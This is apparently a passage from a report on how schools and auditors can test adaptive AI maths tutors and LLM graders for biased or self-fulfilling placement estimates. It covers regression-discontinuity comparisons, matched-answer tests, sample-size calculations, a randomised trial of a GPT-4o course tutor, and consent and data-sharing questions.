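If a tutor or school uses a cut-off score to decide which treatment each student gets, the cut-off method can estimate how that decision affects students near that score.

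Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, applied a version of it at an American middle school where students used IXL, an adaptive mathematics program. Students worked with the software alone in the autumn, and human tutors joined by video in the spring. The tutors regularly checked on students whose previous state test score was below the median for their grade, and helped those at or above it only on request. The researchers compared students' growth on MAP, a separate standardised test, on either side of the median, and subtracted any difference that had already existed in the autumn.

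Growth did not differ significantly at the cut-off. This suggests that students near the middle did about equally well with either kind of help, though there may have been a difference too small for the study to detect. Of the 635 students, 557 had the earlier state test score, and the comparison depends mostly on those near the median. The lower group also got more attention rather than easier work, so the study shows how a school could run this test, not whether a low placement holds students back.

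### Counting moves between levels

An auditor can use the tutor's records to compare how often students move up or down a level each term, looking at groups that started at the same level with similar outside scores. If 15 per cent of native speakers move up from the lower level in a term but only 9 per cent of second-language students do, the tutor may be correcting its mistakes more slowly for the second group. Those students may also have learned less for other reasons, so the difference is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the tutor is at fault.

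A count close to zero is also a warning. Every placement test misjudges some students, so if nobody ever moves up, the system is probably not finding its mistakes. Frequent moves, however, may only mean that the estimate is unstable and is moving students up and down by chance.

### Sending matched answers through the grader

The matched-answer test is meant to detect a grader that keeps making the same mistake, which randomised starts can miss. It covers less of the five-premise argument than the other tests, but it needs few resources and no students.

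The auditor sends the grader pairs of correct answers that differ only in style. The auditor should also send wrong answers in both styles, so that a grader that accepts almost everything does not pass. Someone other than whoever wrote the answers should confirm that each pair has the same content.

The pilot test by Kamalov and colleagues had only 40 pairs of correct answers, too few to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the grader would have to reject at least six answers in one style but accept the same answers in the other, with no errors in the opposite direction. If the true difference is five points, about one in 70 tests of this size would show that. An auditor needs about 160 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and another 160 for each further dialect or subject that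 needs its own result. The auditor should repeat the test whenever the company changes the language model or its instructions.

### Three quantities to report

The first useful figure is the difference in task difficulty between groups with equal outside scores. In the simulation by Kamalov and colleagues, at a 5 per cent grading error rate, misgraded students got tasks that were easier by 0.070 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly twice the gap in final ability. With the neural network, their tasks were still easier by 0.022, although their ability was no lower. A gap in task difficulty can therefore reveal a problem before any student has measurably lost learning.

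The outside score should date from before the students began using the tutor. A later score may include the harm from easier work, so matching students on it would hide the problem. Test scores also contain some chance error. If two groups differ by 0.5 SD on average and 10 per cent of the variation in scores within each group is chance, students from different groups with the same score will still differ in true ability by about 0.05 SD on average. A very small difference in task difficulty may be due only to this difference in ability.

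The time to recover from a wrong start is the number of answers needed to halve the initial gap between randomised groups. The report should also give this time in school days, since 20 answers may take one lesson or a month. It should include the gap that remains at the end of term, because a tutor could correct half of an error quickly and never correct the rest.

The under-placement rate is the share of students capable of a higher level whom the tutor keeps below it. If 200 second-language students can manage class-level work and the tutor keeps 30 of them on easier work, their rate is 15 per cent. If it also keeps 64 of 800 capable native speakers on easier work, their rate is 8 per cent. The auditor has to decide in advance what counts as capable, for example getting 70 per cent right on at least 20 class-level reference tasks.

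Both groups' rates matter, as well as the difference between them. In the simulation, easy tasks given to high-ability students made up 13.8 per cent of all tasks in the misgraded group and 10.5 per cent in the correctly graded group. Reporting only the difference of about 3 percentage points would miss the larger problem of slow updating, which affected both groups.

A company can also calculate simpler figures from its existing records. González-Brenes and Huang, in *Your model is predictive*, propose measuring how many tasks a tutor would give a student and what share the student gets right after the tutor would have stopped. In one of their examples, the learner model gives an almost certain probability after 15 tasks that students have mastered a skill, but the students have only a 65 per cent chance of using it correctly. Separate figures for each group would show which groups get too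 little practice, but these figures rely on answers that a tutor has already selected.

### How many students a trial needs

Even a small average loss can matter. If one student in five loses 0.5 SD because of a low estimate and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 0.1 SD. For a trial that assigns students individually to two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

students per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

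The effect is measured in standard deviations (SD). Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.1 SD, the formula gives about 1,570 students per group, or 3,140 in all. An effect of 0.2 SD needs about 390 per group, while 0.07 SD, the average expectancy effect in ordinary classrooms, needs about 3,200 per group.

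A test before the trial can reduce these numbers. If its scores correlate at 0.8 with the final scores, they account for 64 per cent of the variation between students, and the trial needs about 565 students per group instead of 1,570.

Assigning whole classes increases the number of students the trial needs, because students in the same class tend to have similar results. With classes of 25 and 15 per cent of the variation lying between classes, the trial needs 4.6 times as many students, or about 7,200 per group. A tutor can assign each student separately, which avoids most of this increase.

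Testing whether a low start harms some groups more than others takes even more students. If second-language students are a fifth of the total, detecting whether a low start harms them by 0.1 SD more than it harms others would take about 19,600 students in all, or about 7,100 with the earlier test. A single school has too few students, but a company whose tutor has hundreds of thousands of users could run such a trial in one term.

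### A trial that measured outcomes by group

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI tutor at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in a range of subjects. The researchers grouped similar courses and randomly chose which instructors would offer the tutor, a GPT-4o-based assistant that drew on course materials the instructor had selected.

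Final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor in comparisons between sections of the same course. The estimated loss in the full sample was 0.27 SD, but the evidence for it was weaker. Participation in online course activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes was also 0.90 SD lower with the tutor. The estimated loss in grades was greater for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college.

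Checking the tutor's answers or its popularity would not have revealed these results. The average alone would not have shown the larger loss among first-generation students, who may have fewer other places to get help. Grades are a less independent measure than an outside exam, because instructors may give marks for the activities that students skipped. The 2,379 students also provide less evidence than if they had been assigned individually, because the researchers assigned only 30 instructors and each instructor's students shared the same teaching.

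The trial compared courses with and without the tutor and did not vary the tutor's estimate of any student, so it cannot show whether a wrong estimate persisted or caused the outcome it predicted. The fall in participation may be a simpler explanation for the lower grades. To test for self-fulfilling estimates, the researchers would have had to give every student the tutor and randomise its initial estimates of them.

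### Consent and the risk of harm

Deliberately giving a child a false low estimate would be hard to justify, because the test is meant to find out whether such estimates do harm. Researchers can instead compare the usual estimate with a higher one, much as Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers only about children who would supposedly do well. If the higher estimate is within the tutor's margin of error, nobody knows which starting value is better, so researchers aren't knowingly giving either group worse teaching.

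Starting a student at too high a level can also do harm if the student fails repeatedly and gives up. The researchers should set a stopping rule in advance, such as returning a student to the usual estimate after five wrong answers in a row. They should also check the results partway through the term and end the trial if either group is clearly falling behind.

Families should know about the trial and be able to refuse, but asking for consent affects who takes part. Gurung and colleagues obtained consent for 635 of about 1,000 eligible students. If the forms are only in English, the missing students may include many of those whose answers a grader is most likely to misread. Translated forms and help from the school would reduce this. An auditor can begin with matched answers, which involve no children, and counts of moves, which do not change anyone's teaching.

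### Who has the data and what a school can ask for

The supplier usually has the estimates, the task difficulties and the answers, while the school has examination results and records of students' first language or family income, so neither can calculate most of these measures alone. An independent researcher could combine their records under an agreement that requires names to be removed and allows the data to be used only for the audit.

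Suppliers have little reason to start running these tests. Trials are expensive, as González-Brenes and Huang point out, and a trial could show that a popular product holds some students back. Nižnan and colleagues admit that they would be reluctant to select questions at random on a real system, because that contradicts its "advertised intelligent behavior". Regulation may not lead suppliers to test either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance.

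Kamalov and colleagues suggest that institutions ask suppliers for simulations of how different students would progress over time. These can expose a badly designed task rule, but their results depend on assumptions about how students learn. A school should give more weight to evidence from real use, and before it signs a contract it can ask for:

- the results of the latest matched-answer test, with its date, the number of pairs and the version of the grader
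- the share of tasks that the tutor sets at random, and the results on them for each group
- the time to recover from a wrong start, and whether it comes from students or a simulation
- the number of students who move up and down each term
- a dated export of estimates and task difficulties that the school can match with its own examination results
- permission for an independent researcher to publish the findings, including unfavourable ones

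The school can collect some of this evidence itself, but a school with 600 students could reliably detect only effects of about 0.23 SD or larger in a simple two-group trial. Several districts that use the same tutor could write the same test into their contracts and combine the results.
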